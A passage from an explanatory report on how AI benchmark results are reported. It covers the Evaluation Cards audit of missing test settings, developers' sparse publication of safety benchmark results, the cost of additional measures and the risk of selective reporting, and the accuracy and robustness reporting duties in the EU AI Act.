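The report also recommends statistical models that estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. These can give narrower intervals but require more assumptions, and they provide information that the average leaves out. The average score was about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. The AI models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual fallacy questions, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. The writers may have misjudged the questions, or the questions that are hard for AI models may differ from those that are hard for people.

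Neither calculation allows for requests unlike the test questions, or for leaked answers.

### Tracing a score to its source

Most of these proposals require extra work, and developers have often ignored reporting checklists for that reason. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, therefore built a system that fills in reporting forms automatically. It collects results from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers, combines them with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and matches different names for the same thing. The researchers based the forms' fields on 52 papers about evaluation practice and on interviews with engineers, evaluators and policy staff.

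Each score gets a path with up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, the collection that published the score, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark, and the metric. For example, the path for a claimed GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH lists the MATH family, the firm Artificial Analysis, the 500-problem version, its advanced section, and accuracy. A reader can see from this that the score does not come from the full original test.

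The system also attaches four kinds of information to the results:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available.
- **Completeness:** how much of the expected documentation exists for the benchmark.
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries.
- **Comparability:** whether different set-ups or reporters produced different scores.

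The cards name the missing settings for researchers and give policy staff a plain-language summary. They give no grades and set no pass mark, which avoids another hidden weighting but also means that poor documentation of a score has no consequences unless readers care about it.

### The audit of public results

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Each entry covered one combination of model, benchmark and metric, and 48,698 of the 50,461 entries (96.5%) lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was missing from 93.9%. Every entry for an agent benchmark lacked the evaluation plan and its limits. This omission is serious, given how much GPT-5.4's score on CORE-Bench depended on its scaffold.

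These figures describe only what reached the database, and some of the missing settings may be in the original papers. The typical benchmark also had only 10.7% of the expected documentation, but the system had found a matching description for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The typical benchmark therefore had no matching description, and its low score partly reflects gaps in data collection rather than in what its makers wrote. Having to search an appendix for each setting is still a problem for readers, but fixing it requires better data collection as well as better reporting.

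A fairer comparison comes from 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outsider reported. On average, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained none.

The audit also found that only the developer or only outsiders had reported results for 98.2% of 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of these results came from outsiders. Results from the developer alone made up 15.1% of the combinations for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety ones. The problem is therefore more that hardly anyone repeats a test somebody else has already run than that developers mark their own work unchecked.

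When different organisations did report the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the audit's threshold of 5% in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the threshold is the same for tests of every size. If two independent scores are each about 80% on 100 questions, the standard error of their difference is 5.7 points. Without the settings, a reader cannot tell whether a difference comes from chance, a different prompt or a mistake.

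### Safety measures in developers' reports

When developers launch a model, they choose which results to publish, mostly measures of capability. In its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI checked which benchmark results the developers of seven prominent models from around late 2025 had reported. It looked for nine capability benchmarks, such as GPQA and SWE-bench Verified, and nine benchmarks for safety and responsible use, such as BBQ, a test of bias.

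| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, out of 9 | Safety and responsibility benchmarks reported, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

In total, the developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and 5 of the 63 possible safety and responsibility results. This doesn't prove that they neglected safety. Stanford HAI notes that they also run internal tests and have people attack their models to find weaknesses, but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Fairness is also hard to score with a single measure, since one that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical tool.

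The count also depends on which benchmarks were chosen. A developer that published a detailed safety report using other tests would still have an empty column. Filling the column would not always add a different kind of measure, because some of the nine tests, including SimpleQA, are usually scored by accuracy.

Disclosure in general has also worsened. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies reveal about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies revealed particularly little about training data, computing resources and the effects of their models after release.

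In autumn 2026, outside evaluators supplied some of the missing measures, such as Artificial Analysis's hallucination rates and ARC Prize's run costs, but a buyer had to look for them in different places.

### The cost of more measures, and who picks them

Evaluators can object that every additional measure takes time and money. That is true of some measures but not others.

| Measure | What it needs beyond one ordinary run |
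|---|---|
| Standard error | A short calculation |
| Cost and time per task | A record of each run |
| Wrong answers and abstentions, counted separately | Marking that distinguishes them |
| Results by group | A group label for each question, and enough questions per group |
| Five-run success | Four more runs |
| Robustness to rewording | Reworded questions, and runs on them |

For most benchmarks, there is little excuse for leaving out the first three measures. Whether to report five-run success depends on how much the extra runs cost and what they would add. Testing agent A once on 100 tasks would cost $200, and testing it five times would cost $1,000, an expense that a company about to rely on the agent could easily justify. On FrontierMath Erdős, five runs could cost more than $100,000 and would add very little information about the models that solved nothing the first time.

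A more serious objection is that reporting more measures gives developers more ways to make a model look better than it is. If two equally good models each have an even chance of leading on any of ten unrelated measures, the chance that a given model leads on at least one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Its developer can then put that measure in the headline.

The best protection against selective reporting is to fix the list of measures before anyone knows the results. Dynaboard does this by running every uploaded model on the same tests and publishing all the figures, so a developer cannot leave out the bad ones. Evaluation Cards show readers which information is missing, but they cannot force anyone to run a test. They also have a field for a plan registered in advance, which was empty for every benchmark in the audit. Model cards offer the least protection, because the developer writes the document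 and chooses the metrics and groups.

Government guidance could provide an agreed list of measures, but in the United States it is voluntary and still at an early stage. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a first draft of good practices for testing language models and agents.

### What EU law requires

The European Union has made some reporting compulsory. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also limit the risk that the system's biased outputs will influence its later behaviour.

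Under the EU AI Act, the instructions for use of a high-risk system must state its level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 also requires them to describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the particular groups of people it is meant for. This is close to what Mitchell and colleagues wanted from a model card. But Article 15 sets no minimum score and names no metric, so providers still have considerable freedom to choose a flattering one. It also applies to high-risk systems rather than to general-purpose models as such, so it does not require a company to include robustness figures when it announces a new chatbot.

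Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. When Article 15 takes effect for a particular provider depends on the outcome of that proposal.
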